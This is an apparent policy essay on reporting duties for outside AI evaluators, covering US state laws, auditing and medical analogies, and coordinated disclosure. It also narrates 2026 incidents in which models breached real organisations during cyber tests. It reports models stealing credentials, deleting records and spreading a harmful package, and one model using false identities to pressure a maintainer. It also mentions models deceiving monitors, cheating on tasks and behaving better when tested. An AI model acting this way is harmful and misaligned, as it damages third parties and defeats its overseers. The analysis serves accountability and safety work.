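California's SB 53, passed in 2025, was the first of three similar state laws. Since January 2026, it has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. Illinois later enacted SB 315, which closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

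The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the most relevant law to evaluators because it is the first in the US to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, the act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with its main safety requirements, which include following their own published safety frameworks. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates have combined annual revenue above $500 million.

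The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The report must describe any material departure from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. If the framework promised constant monitoring of internal use, the month without monitoring in the earlier example would belong in the report.

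The auditor reports to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law still allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it allows. The law does not require the auditor to contact the state directly, even if the developer has removed the most serious finding. It also lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor.

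Illinois also does not require the auditor to report a critical safety incident. The developer must report it within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. An evaluator can therefore start the 72-hour period by giving the developer clear evidence. A dated, written notice would be sensible, so that the developer cannot later claim it did not know. The notice could also matter if the developer keeps making a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk. The law excuses such statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith, which is harder to argue after an evaluator has pointed out the error.

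The threshold for an incident is high. Three of the four types in the Illinois definition involve death, bodily injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. If a model broke into a small company's website during a test, the break-in would not normally fall under any of these three types.

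The fourth type of incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The law covers such deception in normal use and most testing, but excludes it in evaluations designed to elicit it. So a developer has no incident to report if an evaluator deliberately provokes a model into evading its monitors, but may have one if the model does so during a test of its coding skills. This distinction makes some sense, because unprovoked deception is usually better evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use. Cheating on a task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, would probably not be enough by itself, because the deception has to target the developer's controls.

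Illinois will also let members of the public report incidents, and an evaluator could presumably use the same channel. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. The evaluator's contract with the developer is a bigger problem. The law stops developers from using contracts to silence a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone at METR may do similar work, but this protection would not apply because they work for METR, not the developer. An evaluator could argue in court that public policy overrides a contract that keeps a serious danger secret, but few small nonprofits would want to risk losing that case.

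Illinois also strengthened its general Whistleblower Act, which now prohibits retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations of the new law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Such laws mainly govern how employers treat their own workers, so they would give little protection to an evaluation firm whose access a developer cuts off.

California's SB 53 also protects covered employees, who can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. New York's general labour law protects some individual independent contractors who report legal violations or dangers to public safety. That might help a consultant whom a developer hires directly, but probably not a consultant's firm.

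Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California bills in September 2026, which CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. The first, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with recognised expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations will report every year to the agency and the Legislature, but only on their own methods, funding and governance. They do not have to pass on what they found at any developer, and no developer has to hire one. The agency must consider material misrepresentations in audit reports when deciding whether to suspend an organisation. Leaving out a serious finding might sometimes count as a misrepresentation, especially if the omission makes the report misleading about the subject it covers.

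The second, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bans unregistered people from selling certain audits after that. It covers audits of the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, so many tests of a model's capabilities would fall outside it. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must give its report to the audited company, and may not stop its employees from whistleblowing or punish them for it. The whistleblowing rule matters because an auditor that wants to keep a client may also want to keep its staff quiet. An earlier version would have banned auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The digest of the enacted version no longer lists this ban, but a developer can still write one into its contract.

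| Rules | Who must report serious incidents | Position of outside evaluators | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a model with systemic risk | No duty to report; individuals working for contractors can be protected as whistleblowers | August 2025 for incident reports, August 2026 for whistleblowers |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Promise of no retaliation for testing released models, under conditions | Voluntary, since 2025 |
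| California SB 53 | Developer | Whistleblower protection covers the developer's own employees | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | No new duty | Designated organisations report on their methods | Agency criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No new duty | Registered auditors report to the audited company and may not silence their staff | January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | General labour law may protect some individual contractors | January 2027 |
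| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Auditors report to the developer; AI whistleblower section covers the developer's own employees | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### The White House accord and Anthropic's proposal

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Because the accord is voluntary, it cannot give the auditor a legal duty to report anything, nor can it override a confidentiality agreement. Unless Congress passes a law, the auditor's contract with the company will determine whether the auditor may report an unexpected finding to the government.

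In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the law require developers of advanced AI to work with at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and details such as a model's size, but would otherwise generally be free to publish, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quotes the proposal in *SB 813*, its analysis of an earlier version of that bill.

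The proposal would reverse the usual starting point, since the evaluator could publish anything the rules did not forbid. An evaluator could probably write that a developer had obstructed it or misled it about which version it was testing. But the proposal mentions conduct "in connection with the review process", so an evaluator that discovered something else would have to rely on the general freedom to publish, and the developer could argue that the facts were proprietary. The proposal would also permit the evaluator to publish but not require it to, so an evaluator worried about losing the next contract could still say nothing.

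### What financial auditors must do

US law gives financial auditors a duty. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies when an auditor of a listed company "detects or otherwise becomes aware of" information suggesting that an illegal act has or may have occurred. It applies even if the auditor was looking for something else and the act seems to have no material effect on the accounts. The auditor then has to go through several steps:

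1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, how it could affect the financial statements, including through fines and damages.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee, or the board if there is no such committee, knows about it.
3. The auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board if three conditions hold. The act has a material effect on the financial statements, senior management has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is serious enough to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
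4. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the auditor does not receive the copy in time, it must resign or send its own report to the SEC within another business day. An auditor that resigns still has to send the report.

Private parties, including investors, cannot sue the auditor over statements in the report it sends under these rules. The company has several chances to correct the problem or report itself, but it cannot stop the process by ignoring the auditor. The standard rises with each step. A hint of illegality is enough for the auditor to start asking questions, but a report to the regulator requires a material effect and a failure by both management and the board to address the problem.

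A similar duty would help AI evaluators in a way that permission to report would not. An evaluator with a legal duty to report could use the exception in OpenAI's terms. The evaluator could also defend a report to the developer more easily if it had no choice about making it. In the comparison from Shlegeris's reader, the sibling would know from the start which secrets had to be shared with the parents.

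Accountants' duty to report has not always worked. Section 10A had been law for about six years when Enron collapsed, and the US General Accounting Office found in 2003 that the SEC had received few reports under it. The low number is hard to interpret because companies may have fixed problems before a report to the SEC was required, or auditors may have avoided concluding that a client had broken the law. A rule that depends on the auditor's judgment will be weaker when the auditor needs the client's money.

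The comparison has larger problems too. A listed company must have an audit, so it cannot avoid Section 10A by refusing to hire an auditor. AI developers can still refuse most outside evaluations, and a duty to report might make them refuse more often. Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028, but only of their compliance with its own law. Accountants can also lose their licences, and a regulator inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees US audit firms. California's registry is a small step in that direction.

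Section 10A's threshold is the hardest part to copy. It depends on illegality and a material effect on financial statements, and accountants have long experience with both. But much of the behaviour that worries AI evaluators is lawful, such as a model recognising tests and behaving better during them, and there is no agreed way to decide how much of this behaviour is too much. A duty to report specific acts, such as false statements to a regulator or a switch to an untested version of a model, would be easier to write than a duty to report "dangerous" behaviour.

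### International accounting standards

ISA 250, the international auditing standard on laws and regulations, gives auditors in many other countries a more flexible rule. An auditor who suspects a breach must learn more about the circumstances and possible effects, and must usually discuss the matter with management and, where appropriate, the board. An auditor who suspects that senior people are involved must raise it with the next higher level of authority. ISA 250 does not itself require the auditor to report to anyone outside the company, but the auditor must determine whether the law or professional ethics rules require a report to an outside authority or make one appropriate.

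Since 2017, the code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) has let an auditor report a client's breach of the law to an appropriate authority in some cases, even if no law requires it, without violating the code's duty of confidentiality. The auditor considers factors including how serious the harm to investors, creditors, employees or the public could be, whether an authority is able to act on the report, and whether the auditor would have credible protection from liability and retaliation. If a breach is about to cause substantial harm, the auditor may report it to the authority immediately, after considering whether to raise it with the company first. The code does not permit disclosures that the law forbids.

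These factors suit AI evaluation fairly well, because the seriousness of a finding does not depend only on its financial effects. An evaluator who learned that a model was about to cause substantial harm could skip the slower steps. But IESBA's code works because professional bodies adopt it and discipline accountants who ignore it. AEF-1, the standard written by AI evaluators, has no comparable force. A developer could ask an evaluator to sign a contract with stricter confidentiality terms than those in AEF-1, and the evaluator would not lose a licence for signing it.

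### Chance discoveries in competition inspections

EU competition law restricts how officials use information they find by chance. The European Commission can inspect companies it suspects of fixing prices or abusing their market power, but its inspection decision must state the subject and purpose. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), a chemical company objected that an investigation relied on information from an earlier inspection about a different plastic. The Court of Justice ruled that the Commission may not use information from an inspection for purposes other than those stated in the decision, because otherwise the company could not defend itself properly or rely on the rules of professional secrecy. But if officials happen to find signs of another breach, the Commission may open a new inquiry to check or add to the information.

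In a later case about the PVC cartel, the Court confirmed that the Commission could ask for the same documents again in the new inquiry and use the new copies as evidence. The second request matters because the company learns from it what the Commission suspects and can respond.

*Deutsche Bahn* (2015) concerned discoveries that were not entirely accidental. The Commission inspected the German railway company over electricity prices, having told its officials beforehand about a separate complaint concerning a subsidiary that ran freight terminals. The officials found documents about the terminals, and the Commission ordered further inspections based on them. The Court accepted that officials need general background about a case, but ruled that the Commission should not have told them about a complaint outside the inspection's subject. It annulled the two decisions ordering the later inspections.

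An evaluator could follow the same reasoning. If it finds the month without monitoring while reading logs for another purpose, it can record the gap and ask the developer to agree to a new question about monitoring. It can then request the relevant records and let the developer answer before it draws a conclusion. If a former employee has already told the evaluator about the gap, the evaluator should not use a cyber test as a pretext to search the logs for it and then call the finding incidental. Doing so would give developers good reason to distrust any later claim that a discovery was accidental.

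The comparison is limited because the Commission has powers that AI evaluators usually lack. Courts restrain its inspectors because companies must submit to them, whereas AI evaluators usually enter by invitation. The Commission can also open a second inquiry without the company's consent. If a developer refuses an evaluator's request for one, the evaluator has no recourse unless a regulator is willing to take over. If evaluators adopted the restriction without the power to start a new inquiry, developers could suppress unwelcome discoveries by keeping the original scope narrow.

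The rule also protects companies and has no obvious application to a model, which has no right of defence. An evaluator can publish a chance observation of the model's behaviour if it explains how it made the observation and the contract allows publication. *Dow Benelux* is no reason to delay warning someone whose system a model has broken into, because the Court was deciding only what officials could use in a case against a company.

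### Agreeing in advance in medicine

Doctors and medical researchers often find things they were not looking for. A brain scan for a psychology study may show a tumour, and a genetic test for one disease may show a high risk of another. Susan Wolf and colleagues (2008), in *Managing Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research*, recommended that researchers plan for such findings before a study begins, explain the plan when asking participants for consent, and sort possible findings by their likely benefit to the participant. Researchers should normally tell participants about a serious, treatable condition, but not about findings that are unlikely to help them or that nobody can interpret.

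In 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics published a list of 56 genes that laboratories should check whenever they sequence a patient's genes for another medical reason, and asked them to report harmful variants to the patient's doctor. Critics objected that patients could not refuse the extra results, and in 2014 the College recommended letting them opt out. Findings from such a list are no longer really incidental, since the laboratory now looks for them. The US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues therefore distinguished these deliberate searches from incidental findings in *Anticipate and Communicate* (2013), and divided incidental findings into those that experts can foresee and those they cannot.

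An AI evaluator and a developer could add a similar list to the contract clause suggested earlier, with a recipient and a deadline for each kind of finding. The list might include a model reaching an outside system, private data in a model's outputs, a model version that does not match the paperwork, and test answers in the training data. The main advantage is probably that the two sides could negotiate these details before either had anything to hide. They could also agree on how serious common kinds of findings must be to require a report, without waiting for a legislature to decide. The list would need a general rule for findings that nobody foresaw, such as passing them to an agreed outside expert.

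A patient who consents to a medical test is usually also the person the finding affects. In AI evaluation, the developer consents, but the finding may affect a company that has never heard of the test. Patients can reasonably refuse information about their own health, but it would make no sense for a developer to refuse on a stranger's behalf. Doctors also owe their patients a duty of care, whereas an evaluator's contract creates duties mainly to the developer. Advance agreement therefore works best for findings about the model and the developer.

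False alarms can also cause harm in medicine. A scan often shows a harmless spot that leads to more scans, worry and sometimes an unnecessary operation. Similarly, a developer that receives dozens of weak reports about odd remarks in a chain of thought may stop reading them carefully. Sorting findings by how useful they are to the recipient, as Wolf and colleagues propose, would help.

### Coordinated disclosure and shared flaws

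Security researchers report unexpected findings through a process called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a software flaw first tells whoever can fix it, then publishes after an agreed time. Google's security research team, Project Zero, normally gives companies 90 days. The delay protects users while the company works on a fix, and the deadline stops the company from keeping the flaw secret forever. If several companies use the faulty software, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all of them.

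AI researchers have been slower to settle on such rules. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that in his earlier work testing software security he had known whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that with AI models he more or less wrote a paper and put it online. He said it was unclear whom to tell. For example, a flaw in a model that a company offers to other businesses affects the developer and every business that has built a product on it.

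*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes based on software security: evaluators should submit standard flaw reports, developers should run programmes to receive them, and developers should give evaluators a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish good-faith testing. The paper calls for a report form that is quick to fill in but gives the developer enough detail to reproduce the flaw and decide how urgent it is. Its questions need to differ depending on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone is using it maliciously.

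They also want developers to coordinate on flaws that transfer between models. Suppose an evaluator testing one company's model finds a type of request that gets past its safeguards, and has good reason to think it works on competitors' models too. Telling only the client leaves the other companies' users exposed, but telling the competitors may break a contract with terms like OpenAI's. A coordinator could warn the other companies about the flaw without naming the tested model. The simplest contract change would let evaluators report transferable flaws to such a coordinator.

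Coordinated disclosure suits flaws that a developer wants to fix, but AI flaws may not have a clean fix. A software company can often repair the faulty code and release an update, whereas training a model to stop one kind of misbehaviour may leave similar behaviour in place or make it harder to see. It is therefore less clear when the waiting period should end. At the Stanford workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented an adapted version called coordinated flaw disclosure, which includes a process for deciding disputes and a scope that changes as people find new uses for a model. A dispute process would help when a developer denies that the behaviour an evaluator reported is a flaw.

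The model also assumes that the company receiving the report did not create the problem deliberately. If the problem is a false statement to customers, a 90-day wait would give the developer 90 more days to sell the product on the basis of that statement. In that case, it would be better to report to a regulator first.

### The case for and against safe harbours

Evaluators want safe harbours partly because some of the most useful tests look like misuse, since the evaluator has to ask for things the developer forbids. Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, told the Stanford workshop that auditors lack protection against retaliation. Harley Geiger, a specialist in security law, pointed to a gap in US legal protections, which mostly cover security research. A researcher looking for bias or harmful outputs may have less protection than one looking for a way to steal data. For example,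 the Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith security researchers concerns testing for and correcting security flaws.

The main argument against a safe harbour is that people can abuse it. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from a model can claim to be testing it, and the developer may not be able to tell from the requests alone. A broad safe harbour could also leave nobody responsible if careless testing harms a third party. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend targeted safe harbours that depend on the auditor following established best practices and do not create a "liability gap". The EU Code's conditions on users' data, disruption and disclosure procedures are one attempt to set such limits.

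Conditions on legal protection cause problems when best practices are unsettled or when the developer decides whether an evaluator has followed them. A company that dislikes a finding can usually point to some rule that the evaluator broke. Geiger also noted that real examples of research that the threat of punishment had prevented would help people argue for legal protection. This suggests that the size of the problem is uncertain, partly because researchers who drop a project seldom say so publicly. A narrow safe harbour still seems worthwhile, provided that someone other than the developer settles disputes about it. Evaluators without a contract need it most, and they can also publish most freely.

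Evaluators who have a contract usually have permission to test, but they also need protection when they pass on what they learned, and a promise about testing may not provide it. The Code of Practice covers both testing and publication, so it is more useful than a promise only not to sue over access. But a developer can make promises only on its own behalf. Even if it agrees not to sue an evaluator or close the evaluator's account, the owner of a website that the model damaged during the test can still bring a claim against both the evaluator and the developer.

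## Real systems breached during tests in 2026 and who was told

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real organisations' systems during cyber tests by one evaluation firm, Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a start-up with offices in Israel and the US that leading developers trust to evaluate their models. Its tests were designed to measure how well a model could attack simulated networks, not whether it would attack an outside party, so the breaches were incidental findings. The first owners Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and the owner of a damaged website can bring a claim only after learning of the damage.

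### The shared fault

The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden in a simulated network. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online. OpenAI (2026) describes the same fault in Irregular's tests of OpenAI models. In one scenario, Irregular gave the target an invented company name that matched a real website, and models from several developers attacked that website.

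Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, an undated post that was online by mid-August, says the firm usually checks whether an invented name belongs to a real company but missed this one because the website was not widely known.

The companies' accounts leave some doubt about why the machines were online. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all call it a misconfiguration, but Anthropic also describes a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular says the access was unintentional, though it argues that realistic tests sometimes need internet access. It plans to agree each test's set-up more clearly with customers. Irregular should have caught the mistake if an engineer left a setting on, but the developer had as much reason to check as Irregular did if the two sides never properly agreed whether the machines would be online. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have tested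 the connections beforehand and read the records more thoroughly.

### A timeline from January to September

Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular published accounts, while Meta and Google gave statements to reporters, so less is known about when Meta and Google learned of their cases. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) reported a January breach that its first search had missed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
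|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gets into real systems |
| April | The earliest of three further Claude incidents takes place |
| May | Google's Gemini gets into three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate attack by its models on the AI platform Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its test records and stops its cyber evaluations |
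| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, though it cannot reach one of them |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| Late July, exact day unknown | Irregular notifies the other developers, by its own account |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its three incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its case |
| 5 August | The Information reports Meta's case, and Meta confirms it |
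| By mid-August | Irregular publishes its account without naming its customers |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| September | Anthropic publishes the January incident |
| 18 September | The Wall Street Journal reports Google's case, and Google confirms it |

The sources differ by a day on when news of the Meta breach came out. Fortune (2026) dates The Information's story to Thursday, which was 6 August. But the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August, and according to a CNN report quoted in Willison (2026), a spokesperson confirmed the breach that same Wednesday. OpenAI's post does not give the date its models entered the website.

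### Why nobody noticed for months

Most of the delay in reporting came before anyone knew of the breaches. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after finding its cases, with a weekend in between, and told the public three days after that. But the earliest of its cases dated from April, and the January case went unnoticed for about seven months.

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after the model had taken hundreds of turns. Evaluators ask the model to carry out attacks in a cyber test, so monitoring software flags most of what it is supposed to do. Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results. These conditions explain fairly well how reviewers could miss a real attack among thousands of simulated ones, but not why nobody noticed that the machines were online, which someone could have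 checked without reading anything the model wrote.

Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had published its account of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found suspicious records on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the second. The evidence had been in its files for up to three months, so an earlier search might have found it just as quickly.

Of the four developers, only Anthropic is known to have found its case before hearing from Irregular. It notified Irregular on 27 July. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, writes that Irregular told the relevant developers in late July, which fits Irregular's own statements. Irregular says it disabled the test and reviewed the logs after working with a customer on the problem. OpenAI heard from Irregular two days after Anthropic's notice, so Anthropic's search probably led to the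 discovery of the other cases.

Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, says instead that Irregular told Google after learning about the attack on Hugging Face. Both events may have prompted the disclosure. No published account suggests that Irregular knew about the breaches in April or May and kept quiet, but the evidence for this comes from Irregular and a customer that had missed the same fault. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents, and may be able to learn more about what Anthropic knew and when.

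Anthropic found the January incident while gathering records for METR as part of the planned investigation. It had not found the incident earlier because its original search of about 141,000 test runs missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

### What the affected organisations knew

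By 30 July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the activity. In the most serious case, the model took login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's September assessment says the model also deleted records, which the July report did not mention. The owner may have gone up to three months without knowing it should change its credentials.

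It can also be unclear who counts as affected. In another incident, a model put a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic notified the registry's team and a security company that owned one of the systems. Anthropic did not say in its July report whether anyone traced the owners of the other 14, but it wrote in September that it had notified all affected parties.

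OpenAI writes only that affected third parties "were notified", and Google that it ensured the three companies "were made aware". Neither says who contacted them or when. Since several developers' models attacked the same website, its owner may have received several warnings about what Irregular considers one problem. Less careful companies might each have assumed that another had sent the warning. A contract could prevent this by requiring the evaluator to send the first notice and the developer to confirm that the owner received it.

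### Google's reasons for staying silent

Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks after Irregular's notice. When it confirmed the breaches, Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped", according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. A spokesperson added that Google had notified authorities but did not say which ones. Google told The Guardian that it had not thought a public statement necessary because the models had caused no damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's view that the model had not acted against its training and that its safety checks had worked as intended.

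These reasons have some merit. The affected companies needed a warning far more than the public did, and Google says they got one. Anthropic had described the fault by the end of July, so a statement from Google would have told other developers little about how to prevent it. The incident-reporting laws then in force probably did not require a statement either, because their thresholds were high.

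Google told reporters that it learned about the breaches from Irregular in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026). If so, no check at Google had alerted the company in the roughly two months since May, which makes the claim that safety checks worked harder to accept. The model's own restraint may have limited the damage, but only after it had entered three companies' systems.

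One of Anthropic's incidents also shows why a model's decision to stop is weak evidence that it would stop again. An internal research model ended its attack once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later reran the model from different points in the record, and in most of those reruns it continued the attack. Gemini stopped three times out of three, which is better evidence than a single case, but Google has not published a comparable experiment. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) points out that Google has not said which Gemini model was involved.

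TechSpot also complains that Google kept the matter quiet "for months", which is slightly unfair if the count starts when Google found out. The Guardian contrasts Google with Anthropic and OpenAI, which announced their cases voluntarily. Meta is closer to Google, since The News reports that it issued its statement on the same day as The Information's story. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Simon and Huo, 2026) calls that statement "very brief and vague". In it, Meta said that the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, also cites an unnamed source who said that the model had changed the company's internal systems.

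Even a short statement lets outsiders ask questions. Two days after Meta's statement, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's office wrote to the company about how it contains models, conducts monitoring, and authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Google could have faced the same questions in August if it had made a statement. Because it said nothing, legislators were discussing these incidents without knowing that a fourth large developer was involved.

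The developers that disclosed breaches mostly gave reasons concerning the rest of the industry. Anthropic wanted other companies to search their own records and hoped for a wider discussion of how to test capable models both safely and realistically. OpenAI wanted shared standards for testing environments and said it would set up clearer procedures for notifying others about incidents. Anthropic's reason is more persuasive because its own search, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, had just uncovered breaches that nobody knew about.

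Announcing the news themselves also let these companies present it favourably. In its July report, Anthropic listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's and called its own closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it withdrew some of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed, and that its wish to publish quickly had limited the first analysis. Fast disclosure still seems right when outsiders are at risk, but a first report should probably stick to what happened and leave the model's motives for later.

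### How one fault looked like four events

News that Claude had broken into three organisations came out on 30 July. News about OpenAI's models followed on 4 August, Meta's on 5 August, and Gemini on 18 September. Constantin argues that this sequence made a problem at one supplier look like four companies separately losing control of their models, and that a supplier's mistake and a sudden change in what models can do call for different responses.

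Each developer described only its own models and did not name the organisations affected, so readers could not tell that some of the breaches had hit the same website, or how many organisations had been affected in total. Reporters sometimes confused the date of an announcement with the date of the event. TechRadar suggested that Gemini's breaches in May might be the earliest and placed the others in July, although Anthropic had already reported incidents from January and April. Antena 3 attributed the Hugging Face attack to Irregular's tests as well, but OpenAI says it was separate.

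Irregular was best placed to correct this because it knew which customers the fault had affected. It told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers, and OpenAI mentioned this in its August post without naming those developers. In its own post, Irregular referred to "a few of our customers". It said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" out of respect for their processes, yet Google had not commented publicly by then. Irregular may not have counted Google among those customers, since elsewhere in the post it wrote more cautiously that the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. Either way, anyone who read the post in August would have had good reason to think that every affected developer had come forward.

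Irregular did not say that a contract stopped it from speaking sooner, though like any contractor it has commercial reasons to be discreet. Unless its agreements treated even this as confidential, it could have announced on 30 July that one fault had affected several customers, without naming them. A neutral coordinator, like those who handle disclosures of software flaws, could also have made the announcement.

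Treating the incidents as one issue can also hide differences between them. Irregular traces the fault to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. All the cases may have shared only the open internet connection. Irregular also argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the website lacked common security practices and most leading models could have broken into it easily. That is reasonable as a comment on hacking skill, but Anthropic's models reacted differently from one another when they saw signs that a target was real. Those differences are evidence about the models, regardless of how the machines came to be online.

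### The UK AI Security Institute's July runs

While Anthropic was reviewing its records, UK AISI had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. Unlike Irregular, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. Between 25 and 28 July, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

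In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure one of its maintainers. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

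AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes, stopped the evaluation, and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, so it was fortunate that general security monitoring caught the activity. By then, the models had been acting outside their scope for up to three days, compared with months in Irregular's tests.

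Before publishing its report, AISI informed GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, and worked with it to remove what the model had left behind and notify the users the model had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity, and the report was public by 5 August. A developer might reasonably want to hear sooner, in case the same model is running in other tests.

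The report names the models and gives the number of actions for each. It also lists AISI's mistakes. Some prompts wrongly led the model to believe it could not solve the exercise without leaving the permitted area, and AISI was too slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access as models improved. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, which matters because AISI was otherwise investigating itself.

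A public body can make some of these disclosures more easily than a contractor. AISI does not depend on the developers it tests for its next contract, so it risks less by naming their models. It could cover two developers in one report, whereas Irregular let each of its customers disclose first. It could also refer the public to the government's cyber security agency for advice and an early-warning service. No law required Irregular to share its list of affected customers with a body like this, but if it had done so in late July, one notice could have covered all four developers.

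But circumstances partly explain the contrast. AISI was reporting a fault in its own test, with two developers involved and no known damage. It relies on developers for access to versions of their models without filters, so it has relationships to protect as well. Its handling of this incident does not show that it would publish an embarrassing discovery about a developer as quickly, or that it would do so if ministers saw a national security reason to wait.

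### How common such incidents are

Dated accounts like these are good evidence of how long warnings took and where nobody had a duty to give one, but much weaker evidence of how often models get into real systems during tests. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The difference means little, because AISI deliberately left internet access open and counted lesser actions, such as registering outside accounts, as well as attempted attacks. Its runs were also not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

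After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Later disclosures brought the number of developers to four, but all four had used the same faulty test environment, so their disclosures are not four independent signs of a wider problem.

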